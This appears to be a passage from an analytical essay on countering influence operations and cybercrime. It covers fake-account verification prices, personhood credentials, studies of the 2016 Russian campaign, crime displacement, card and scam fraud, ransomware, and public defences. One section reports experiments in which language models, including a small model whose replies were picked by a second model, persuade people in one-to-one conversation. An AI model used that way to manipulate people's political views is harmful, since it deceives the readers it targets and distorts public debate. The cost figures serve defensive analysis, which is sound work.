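Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge studied this trade in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*. They tracked daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025:

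| Country or platform | Price per verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $8,900 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $1,100 |
| X | $0.10 | $1,000 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Fake accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram are expensive partly because other users can see an account's phone number, so an operation aimed at Brazilians needs Brazilian numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as local in another.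 Japan's strict rules therefore do little to protect Japanese Facebook users, because an influence operation can buy accounts registered in a country where they are cheaper.

Cheap verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference arose because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, while a number from a physical SIM looks like any customer's. At the average American price, a buyer who had to pay for every attempt would spend about $12,400 on 10,000 working accounts from the first vendor and at most $2,900 from the second.

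Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post. Verification is only part of the expense, since an operator also needs to disguise where the accounts log in from and supply them with posts. A language model makes the posts much cheaper but doesn't lower the price of a SIM card.

An operator also has to replace the accounts that a platform removes. The yearly cost of keeping 10,000 accounts running is

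10,000 × price per account × 365 / average lifetime in days

If fake accounts cost 10 cents each and last 30 days, the total cost is about $12,000. It rises to $122,000 if the platform finds the accounts within three days on average, and to $1.2 million if verification also costs $1. Faster removal and more expensive accounts therefore reinforce each other.

Governments can raise the price of fake accounts by restricting SIM farms. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to vote to outlaw them. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, though vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

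### Asking for a face or a fingerprint

Some platforms now ask suspicious accounts for more than a phone number. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X sends them a liveness check, which users pass by recording a selfie video or unlocking their phone with a face or fingerprint. Reddit announced a similar check in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that it will affect only the rare accounts that seem "fishy".

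These checks can stop a fully automated account, but they don't show that each account has a different owner. If a worker takes 20 seconds to pass a check, 10,000 checks take about 56 hours and would cost less than $300 at $5 an hour. The platform can raise that cost by detecting when the same few phones are used to pass many checks, which forces the operator to buy more phones.

### Making accounts less useful

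A platform can stop new accounts from posting links or messaging strangers for their first month. An operator can wait out the month or buy older accounts from resellers. An operator who waits may lose some accounts, because the platform may find them in the meantime. If it removes 2% of them a day, only 55% survive for 30 days, so an operator who wants 10,000 usable accounts has to start with about 18,300. Honest newcomers have to wait too, including someone who joins to share a link about a flood in their town.

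Platforms can also give less weight in ranking to accounts that have not earned trust. If a like from a new account counted for a hundredth of a normal one, 10,000 fake likes from new accounts would lift a post no more than 100 normal likes. Operators can respond by hijacking accounts with a good history or by getting real people to repost their material. Platforms would find it hard to discount those people's reposts without penalising users who have done nothing wrong.

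Removing advertising income deters people who run fake accounts for money. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* cites tests for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views. If a platform paid $2 per 1,000 views without checking them, they would earn $180. The platform can remove the profit by discarding suspicious views before paying. The operator may then move to a less careful advertising network or use the accounts to promote a scam. A government-funded operation doesn't need the income.

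Labels are meant to show readers where something came from. A camera can sign a photo to show that nobody has altered it since, and an AI model can put a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in what it generates. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that users of some open models can delete the watermarking step from the code. People running fake accounts can also avoid such labels by reposting what real people have written.

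Country labels, which X has introduced, could make the price differences matter more. If Japanese readers ignored political accounts from abroad, an operator targeting them would need Japanese accounts, which cost $49,300 for 10,000, compared with $800 for the same number of Russian ones. But many vendors sell ways to disguise an account's location, so a label may also make a well-disguised foreign account more convincing.

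### One person, one credential

A more ambitious proposal is to let people prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues call this a personhood credential. They leave the technical design open, but a common one works like this:

1. *Enrolment.* Someone visits an issuer, such as a passport office, which checks that it has not already given them a credential. Their phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
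2. *Signing up.* The phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a code. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that the code comes from a certified secret without revealing which one.
3. *Enforcing the limit.* The same person always produces the same code on that platform, so the platform can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. On any other platform the code is different, so the two can't use their codes to match up their users.

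Even if the issuer and the platform compared records, they could not use the credential to identify the account's owner. The scheme relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break sound cryptography.

Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. Somebody who enrolled with five issuers could open five accounts, still far fewer than 10,000. The credential limits how many accounts one person can run, but it doesn't stop the holder from letting a model write all the posts or from posting things that are false.

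The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* reports that World had scanned 18 million people by April 2026 and was working with companies such as Zoom and Tinder. In October it launched tools for banks and for people who use AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). World's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where some of the credential paper's authors worked, though the paper says it endorses no particular system.

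Eighteen million people is far too few for a large platform to require the credential, so for now it can only be optional. Reported totals can also overstate how many people have been verified. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) describes a rival, Humanity Protocol, that reported more than eight million IDs. In leaked audio, its founder said that many belonged to bots and that perhaps a million people had been verified.

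### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

A zero-knowledge proof protects people when they use a credential, but it can't protect data the issuer collected at enrolment. World says it deletes the iris image after turning it into a code. Authorities in several countries have disputed this or restricted the project over privacy, and Colombia ordered it to close permanently. Websites can also recognise visitors by other means, such as their browser settings. Some people may therefore distrust the promise of anonymity and say less online.

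Credentials based on official documents would exclude many people at first, since about 850 million have no official ID. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents. If platforms then ranked unverified accounts lower, the people with most reason to stay anonymous would lose much of their audience.

Others may sell their credentials. In 2023 a Chinese outlet reported that traders were offering iris scans for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, though it did not establish whether the scans were genuine. ForkLog reports that Worldcoin said it had found a few hundred cases of fraud and acknowledged that its precautions could not fully prevent collusion.

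At $30 each, 10,000 credentials would cost $300,000, or 300 times as much as 10,000 phone verifications on X. If each credential could verify three accounts, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $100,000. Either figure would deter most spammers but perhaps not a government. The real price could be higher, because a seller gives up the chance to use the credential themselves. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that at least 400,000 people in São Paulo had their irises scanned over about three months in return for roughly $105 each in cryptocurrency. These people were paid to enroll rather than to sell their credentials, but the turnout shows how many will take part for that much money.

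Requiring account holders to reconfirm their identity every few months would force anyone who bought an account to find the seller again for each check. It would do less to prevent account rental, where the owner keeps the phone and passes each check for a fee.

### How much removal achieves

Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). If each replacement needed a 10-cent phone verification, replacing them all would cost their owners a total of $10,000 a day. Losing an account that has built up followers over two years is a bigger setback than losing a new one, so the number of removals is a poor measure of the damage to an operation.

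How long a network stays up and how quickly it returns are more informative than a count of deleted accounts. A network that runs for ten days and takes ten days to rebuild is active half the time, but if it rebuilds in one day, it is active 91% of the time. CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, kept growing after researchers exposed it. Platforms could publish how soon the same devices or payment cards reappear after a removal.

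In NATO's 2022–2023 tests, much of the fake engagement that researchers bought stayed up even after they reported it. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* concluded that platforms had become worse at preventing manipulation since 2021. Those results are now old, but buying fake engagement is still a good way to test platforms, because the researchers know exactly which activity is fake.

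### Whether the Russian accounts of 2016 changed votes

The best-studied operation is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American users during the campaign and checked which of the agency's posts had appeared in their feeds.

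They estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one such post. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who mostly supported Trump already, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

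People with more of these posts in their feeds showed no measurable difference from other people in how their views or votes changed. The estimated effect was a 0.18-percentage-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. A 0.78-point rise could matter in a close state, since Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. But the estimate applies to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been about a fifth as large.

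Most exposure in the study came from ordinary users' reposts, which made up 75% to 80% of it by election day, so discounting only the fake accounts would have missed much of it. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of what people saw, so finding those few early would have reduced exposure more than removing thousands of the others. The study was not an experiment, and it did not cover other platforms or Russia's hacking of emails.

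Fake commenters can also do harm without persuading any reader, by misleading officials about what the public wants. Adler and colleagues cite the nearly 18 million bot-generated comments that an American regulator received in 2017 when it asked for the public's views on internet rules.

### Persuasion by conversation

The Russian accounts mostly broadcast posts, whereas an AI-run account can argue with people individually. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people no model had tried to persuade.

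A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Including many facts worked much better, but the most persuasive models tended to get more of their facts wrong.

Small open-weight models can be persuasive too. The researchers had Llama 3.1-8B write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the most persuasive one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching one version of the far larger GPT-4o. But the second model was a specially trained GPT-4o, so an operation that wanted to avoid hosted models altogether would have to train a replacement.

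The effects may extend beyond opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on participants' actions as well as their opinions.

These results don't measure the effect of a real campaign, because the researchers paid people to take part. The average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes, and few people would argue about housing policy with a stranger online for that long. Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments.

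Suppose a million people come across a campaign's accounts, 1% reply, and a tenth of those stay for a full conversation. If each of these 1,000 people moves ten points and keeps 40% of the change after a month, the average shift across the million is 0.004 points. These rates are invented, and a campaign could do better by concentrating on undecided voters in a close race. A campaign with 10,000 accounts, each holding ten long conversations a day, could also reach 100,000 people daily if it found enough willing to talk. The 2016 results therefore offer only limited reassurance about AI-run accounts.

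### Judging success without a loss figure

A bank can add up what its customers lost to scams and see whether the total falls after it introduces a new check. Influence operations have no equivalent total, because people whose opinions changed may not know that a fake account was responsible, and nobody can put a monetary value on a change in opinion.

Platforms often report how many fake accounts they removed. If that number doubles, the platform may have become better at finding fakes, or there may be twice as many fakes. Comparing platforms doesn't show which explanation is right either, because, as Adler and colleagues note, there is no standard way to measure how common fake accounts are. The price of a verification depends less on what platforms choose to report, but it can rise because defences have improved or because an election has increased demand.

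A platform could get a better answer by ranking posts from untrusted accounts lower for a random half of its users and then surveying both halves. It could measure the difference in exposure fairly easily, but a difference in opinion would be much harder to detect. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the platform would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. Surveying the same people before and after the change would reduce that number.

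## Where attackers go next, and who stays exposed

Criminologists call it displacement when attackers respond to a hardened target by switching to another target, method or place. If a scammer gives up on one bank's customers and robs another's, the first bank's fraud figures improve but the public is no safer. Hardening can also protect people who didn't pay for it, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars may avoid a whole street because they don't know which houses have alarms.

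### What research on ordinary crime found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier instead of trying to reform offenders. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* counts 572 checks. Of these, 146 (26%) found displacement and 152 (27%) found diffusion of benefits.

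| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In 13 of the studies, the researchers could compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented. On average, the projects prevented more crime than they moved, so they were still worthwhile.

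This is less reassuring for online crime, because most of the encouraging results are about whether crime moves to another place. Someone attacking over the internet doesn't have to travel, and is more likely to change the target, the method or the type of crime. The rows for those three changes contain 269 checks in total, of which 27% found displacement and only 17% found diffusion.

The reasons burglars stay put also apply less online. Offenders tend to keep to places and methods they know, and learning a new method takes time, but a language model can shorten that time. Diffusion depends partly on offenders overestimating how far the protection extends, but an attacker who can scan a million computers doesn't have to guess which ones are protected. The Center also notes that career criminals and people who commit crimes for money are more likely to move than casual offenders, and that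 studies may miss a switch to internet fraud because it is hard to detect.

### Chip cards

A magnetic stripe gives the shop the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment, and the key is very hard to copy. British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006, but the chips didn't protect online purchases, where the buyer only typed in numbers, or purchases in countries whose tills still read the stripe.

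Fraudsters used both gaps. In the first half of 2007, card fraud within the UK fell by 4% to £155 million, but fraud abroad on UK cards rose by 126% to £109 million, according to The Independent's *Card fraudsters find fertile new territory* (2007). In pounds, the rise abroad was about nine times the fall in the UK.

A lecture from the University of Cambridge (2020) compares the effect of chip cards to bulldozing a floodplain. Its fraud totals, which include online and telephone banking fraud, rose from £504.7 million in 2004 to £676.8 million in 2008, fell to £479 million in 2009 and reached £844.9 million in 2018. Chip cards would have looked like a failure in 2008 and might have looked like a modest success a year later.

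Card fraud losses have fallen since 2016, especially relative to how much people spend by card. UK Finance figures show that counterfeit card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, while all card losses fell only from £618.1 million to £594.9 million. Losses per £100 spent fell from 8.4p to 5.7p. At the 2016 rate, losses in 2025 would have been about £280 million higher. Chips weren't the only cause, since banks also added checks on online purchases. Those checks cut the average loss from remote purchase fraud from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million.

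Online card fraud didn't rise suddenly in the United States after it began switching to chip cards in 2015. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, gives two likely reasons. American banks and shops already had fairly good tools for detecting online fraud, and thieves had little need to move online because they could still copy the magnetic stripe and many purchases didn't require a PIN. According to Kansas City Fed figures for 2023, in-person debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard came to 14.2 cents per $100 spent in the United States, compared with 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. So when attackers don't move to a new target, it may be because the defence on the old one isn't working very well.

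Australia and France had high rates of online card fraud for years after they switched to chip cards, then brought them down with stronger customer checks and real-time monitoring. On balance, chips probably helped reduce fraud relative to spending, but banks had to tackle online fraud as well to get much of the benefit.

### Scams that avoid the bank's best checks

British losses to authorised push payment scams have shifted in a similar way. UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In redirection scams, the victim means to pay somebody genuine, such as a builder, but the scammer diverts the money. In malicious payee scams, the victim pays the intended person, but for a fake investment or a car that doesn't exist.

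| UK losses | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection scams | £220.3m | £139.3m | −£81.0m |
| Malicious payee scams | £200.5m | £437.2m | +£236.7m |

Name checks and warnings work much better against redirection, so it makes sense that scammers would change their story. But displacement can't easily explain the whole table, because even if every pound that disappeared from the first row had moved to the second, it would account for only about a third of the increase there. Some of the investment losses also come from scams that began years earlier.

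Total harm has clearly risen and is still rising. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised scams reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Even so, the defences may be helping. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, while national losses rose by 19%. If attempts grew as fast nationwide, the average loss per attempt fell by about a quarter.

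Scam losses have also grown on payments outside the UK's refund rules. Which? (2026), a consumer organisation, points to international transfers, where losses rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025, and transfers within the same bank, where they rose from £2.6 million to £9.2 million. The combined increase is about £50 million a year. Frontier Economics found that losses over Faster Payments fell by about £73 million a year after the rules began, so displacement to these other routes could have cancelled up to 70% of the improvement.

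The true share is probably lower, because more than half of the international rise had happened by the end of 2024, when the refund rules were less than three months old. Nobody has traced individual scammers from one route to another. Banks could start by checking whether mule accounts that used to receive domestic payments now receive foreign ones.

### Ransomware and the size of the victim

Some recent evidence suggests that ransomware gangs are turning slightly more to large companies, rather than leaving them for smaller, weaker ones. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) reports that companies with 11 to 10,000 employees made up 75% of cases in the second quarter of 2026. Larger companies made up 19%, up from 14% the quarter before. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) described gangs that used to attack only smaller companies beginning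 to attack large ones. Coveware helps victims respond to extortion, so a school that can't afford such help may never appear in its figures.

Large companies face bigger ransom demands, but they cost more to attack and pay less often. That may be why most gangs still target mid-sized companies.

There is better evidence that attackers are changing their methods and moving towards threats to publish stolen files, which backups can't counter. The average ransom in Coveware's cases rose by 176% in the second quarter, to $1.9 million, partly because of a few very large payments over stolen data. That average can fall just as quickly the next quarter.

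The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis expects 2025 payments to reach $900 million once it has identified them all, compared with $892 million in 2024. Average takings per claimed attack therefore fell by about a third, but the increase in attacks offset the decline.

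That is roughly what the earlier profit calculation predicts when attempts get cheaper and defences get better. Victims still fare badly, because a company that refuses to pay has to rebuild its systems anyway. In the survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the average recovery cost $1.7 million, 11% more than a year before. Total harm probably rose even though the gangs' income barely changed.

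### Influence campaigns on smaller platforms

Influence operations have no loss figures, so the evidence here is much more limited. In 2020 the research company Graphika found a suspected Russian operation aimed at right-wing Americans on Gab and Parler, two small platforms with little moderation. Its presence there doesn't establish that stricter rules elsewhere pushed it out, because its intended audience was there too.

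A study of genuine communities gives some idea of what groups lose when they move to another platform. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two groups that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. Members of one, a forum for Trump supporters, also became more hostile.

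An influence operation that moves to another platform would probably lose reach too, and the people it still reached would mostly agree with it already. This helps defenders if the operation aimed to sway an election, but perhaps not if it aimed to push a few people towards violence. The operation can also publish on Telegram and rely on sympathetic users to repost its material on X, much as ordinary users spread the Russian posts in 2016.

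### Who can't harden themselves

Attackers who do move will find many organisations that can't follow the banks' example. Besides schools and hospitals, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists power grids and small government agencies.

Smaller organisations are less likely to stop an attack early. In Sophos's survey, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. A village school or small clinic has far fewer than 100 employees and may do worse still.

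Local and state governments were the most likely to pay ransoms. Of those whose data was encrypted, 72% paid, compared with 48% of all such victims. A council can't close for a month while it rebuilds its housing and benefits systems.

Public services probably make up a smaller share of ransomware victims than confirmed attacks suggest. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) counted 193 confirmed attacks in the first quarter of 2026, and 37% of them hit government, healthcare or education. Among the 2,007 attacks that gangs claimed but nobody confirmed, the share was only 10%. Public bodies often have to disclose an attack, whereas a private company may keep quiet, so the true share is probably closer to 10%. Public services are exposed more because they cope badly with attacks than because gangs single them out.

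The shortages differ from one kind of organisation to another:

- *Schools* lack staff. In a 2023 survey by CoSN, an association for school technology managers, about two-thirds of American districts had no full-time employee dedicated to cybersecurity.
- *Hospitals* depend on suppliers they don't control. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One hospital trust later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.
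- *Small water utilities* often lack even a plan. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected broke basic rules on assessing risks and preparing for emergencies. Some still used the passwords their equipment came with.
- *Volunteer software projects* lack paid time for the reviewing that already overwhelms them. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers were unpaid.

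Poorer countries can have all of these problems at once, along with older phones and computers that no longer get updates. Costa Rica, which is far from the poorest, declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware hit its finance ministry and other public bodies. The US later promised $25 million to help it recover. A poorer country with fewer allies might wait a long time for similar help.

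Somebody else has to protect these organisations, because telling them to follow best practice won't do much. A school secretary who also looks after the computers, for example, can't run a monitoring centre at night.

### Protecting many at once

The quickest way to protect people who do nothing is to change what their software does by default. For years, attackers sent Word and Excel files containing macros, small programs that ran once the recipient clicked a button. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet. The email security company Proofpoint saw the use of macro attachments fall by about 66% between October 2021, when Microsoft started announcing such changes, and June 2022. A school with no security staff got this protection by updating Office.

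Attackers adapted by switching to other file types, such as disk images and compressed archives, whose use Proofpoint saw rise by nearly 175% over the same months. The two percentages start from different numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose. But attackers had to change their method for every target, which is better than if they had kept it and moved from organizations that had blocked macros to others, such as schools, that hadn't.

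Network operators can also filter traffic for all their customers. When someone clicks a link, their computer first looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service, usually run by the internet provider. A protective service checks the site's name against a list of known malicious sites and blocks the lookup if it finds a match. A single report of a malicious site can then protect millions of people. Britain's NCSC offers such a service free to public bodies, including schools.

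Filtering is weakest in the first hours of an attack. If half the victims click within six hours and operators take six hours to list a site, the filter can stop at most half of them. A model that helps a scammer produce new sites quickly would make this worse. Operators also have to correct mistakes promptly, because a wrong entry could cut an honest business off from most of its customers.

Sharing information between industries seems promising too. UK Finance says that in a trial, giving a major platform the banks' intelligence raised its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. British mobile networks also send banks live signals that may indicate a scam, though UK Finance does not say how many scams this has stopped.

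Some shared schemes depend on people rather than software. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 calls, and the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, police arrested roofers outside a bank after they had followed two vulnerable customers there for a second payment of £15,000. A specialist police unit funded by the banks says it prevented £273 million of fraud in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than a quarter of the unit's total since 2004, so one or two big cases may explain the jump. The figures for prevented losses are all estimates of what would have happened otherwise, made by organisations that have a reason to want them high.

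Public money for weaker organisations exists, but there is little of it:

| Programme | Budget | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US pilot for schools and libraries | $200 million over three years | Applicants asked for $3.7 billion |
| US state and local cybersecurity grants | $1 billion over four years, with $91.7 million in the 2025 round | About $1,000 for each of some 90,000 local governments in 2025 |
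| EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which pays for emergency help | €36 million over three years | About €440,000 a year for each member state |

None of these budgets shows how many attacks the money prevented. The American schools pilot could produce good evidence because it turned away most of its applicants. Researchers could run a reasonably fair test by comparing break-ins at districts that narrowly won a place with break-ins at districts that narrowly missed out.

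Shared services can also lose their funding quickly. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gave American states, towns and schools free warnings, monitoring and web filtering. The federal government stopped funding the center in September 2025, and the center began charging for membership. The smallest members, who most needed a free service, are presumably least able to pay.

Relying on one supplier also means that a single breach can expose all its customers. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to get into PowerSchool, which stores records for thousands of schools, and took data on tens of millions of students. No single district could have prevented it. Coveware describes gangs attacking many large companies at once through the file-transfer products and online services those companies share. A shared supplier should therefore meet a much higher security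 standard than any of its customers would need to meet alone.

### Can governments act in time?

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the neglect of resilience to how many institutions have to cooperate on it. In the United States, decades of added procedures have given more and more people the power to stop or delay a policy. They point out that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures with support on both sides of the AI debate, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

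In March 2023, for example, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations challenged the order in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The objectors had reasonable worries about cost and legal authority, but the water systems ended up no better protected.

Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. They would address weak government by making ordinary policymaking work better, which would also help with later technologies.

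A new grant programme could take longer to set up than the threat allows. Congress created the state and local grants in November 2021, and the government invited the first applications ten months later. AISI puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months. On that schedule and with that lag, a programme prompted by a closed model's hacking skills would not yet be taking applications when an open-weight model with the same skills came out.

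How much it matters that some agencies fail to act in time depends on whether a defence needs all of them. Suppose ten agencies each have an independent 80% chance of acting in time. If the defence works only when all ten act, it has an 11% chance of being ready. If each agency protects its own tenth of the country, then on average 80% of the country is protected.

But displacement may undo part of that second result. If attackers all move to unprotected targets, the unprotected fifth of the country receives the attacks meant for everyone, and total harm may hardly fall. The towns that act last would then be worse off than if nobody had acted. The crime studies suggest that displacement is usually far from complete, though they are less reassuring about criminals who want money and can reach any target remotely.

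Kapoor and Narayanan propose using whatever months a delay provides to build resilience. Governments could do that faster by starting with measures that need very few decisions. Microsoft, for example, blocked macros without needing 90,000 local governments to agree. A government can refuse to buy products with shared default passwords, or pay a few network operators to filter malicious sites for every school, without waiting for each school to hire somebody. The slower grants can then go to places that no default setting will reach, such as a water plant with 20-year-old controllers and one part-time technician.
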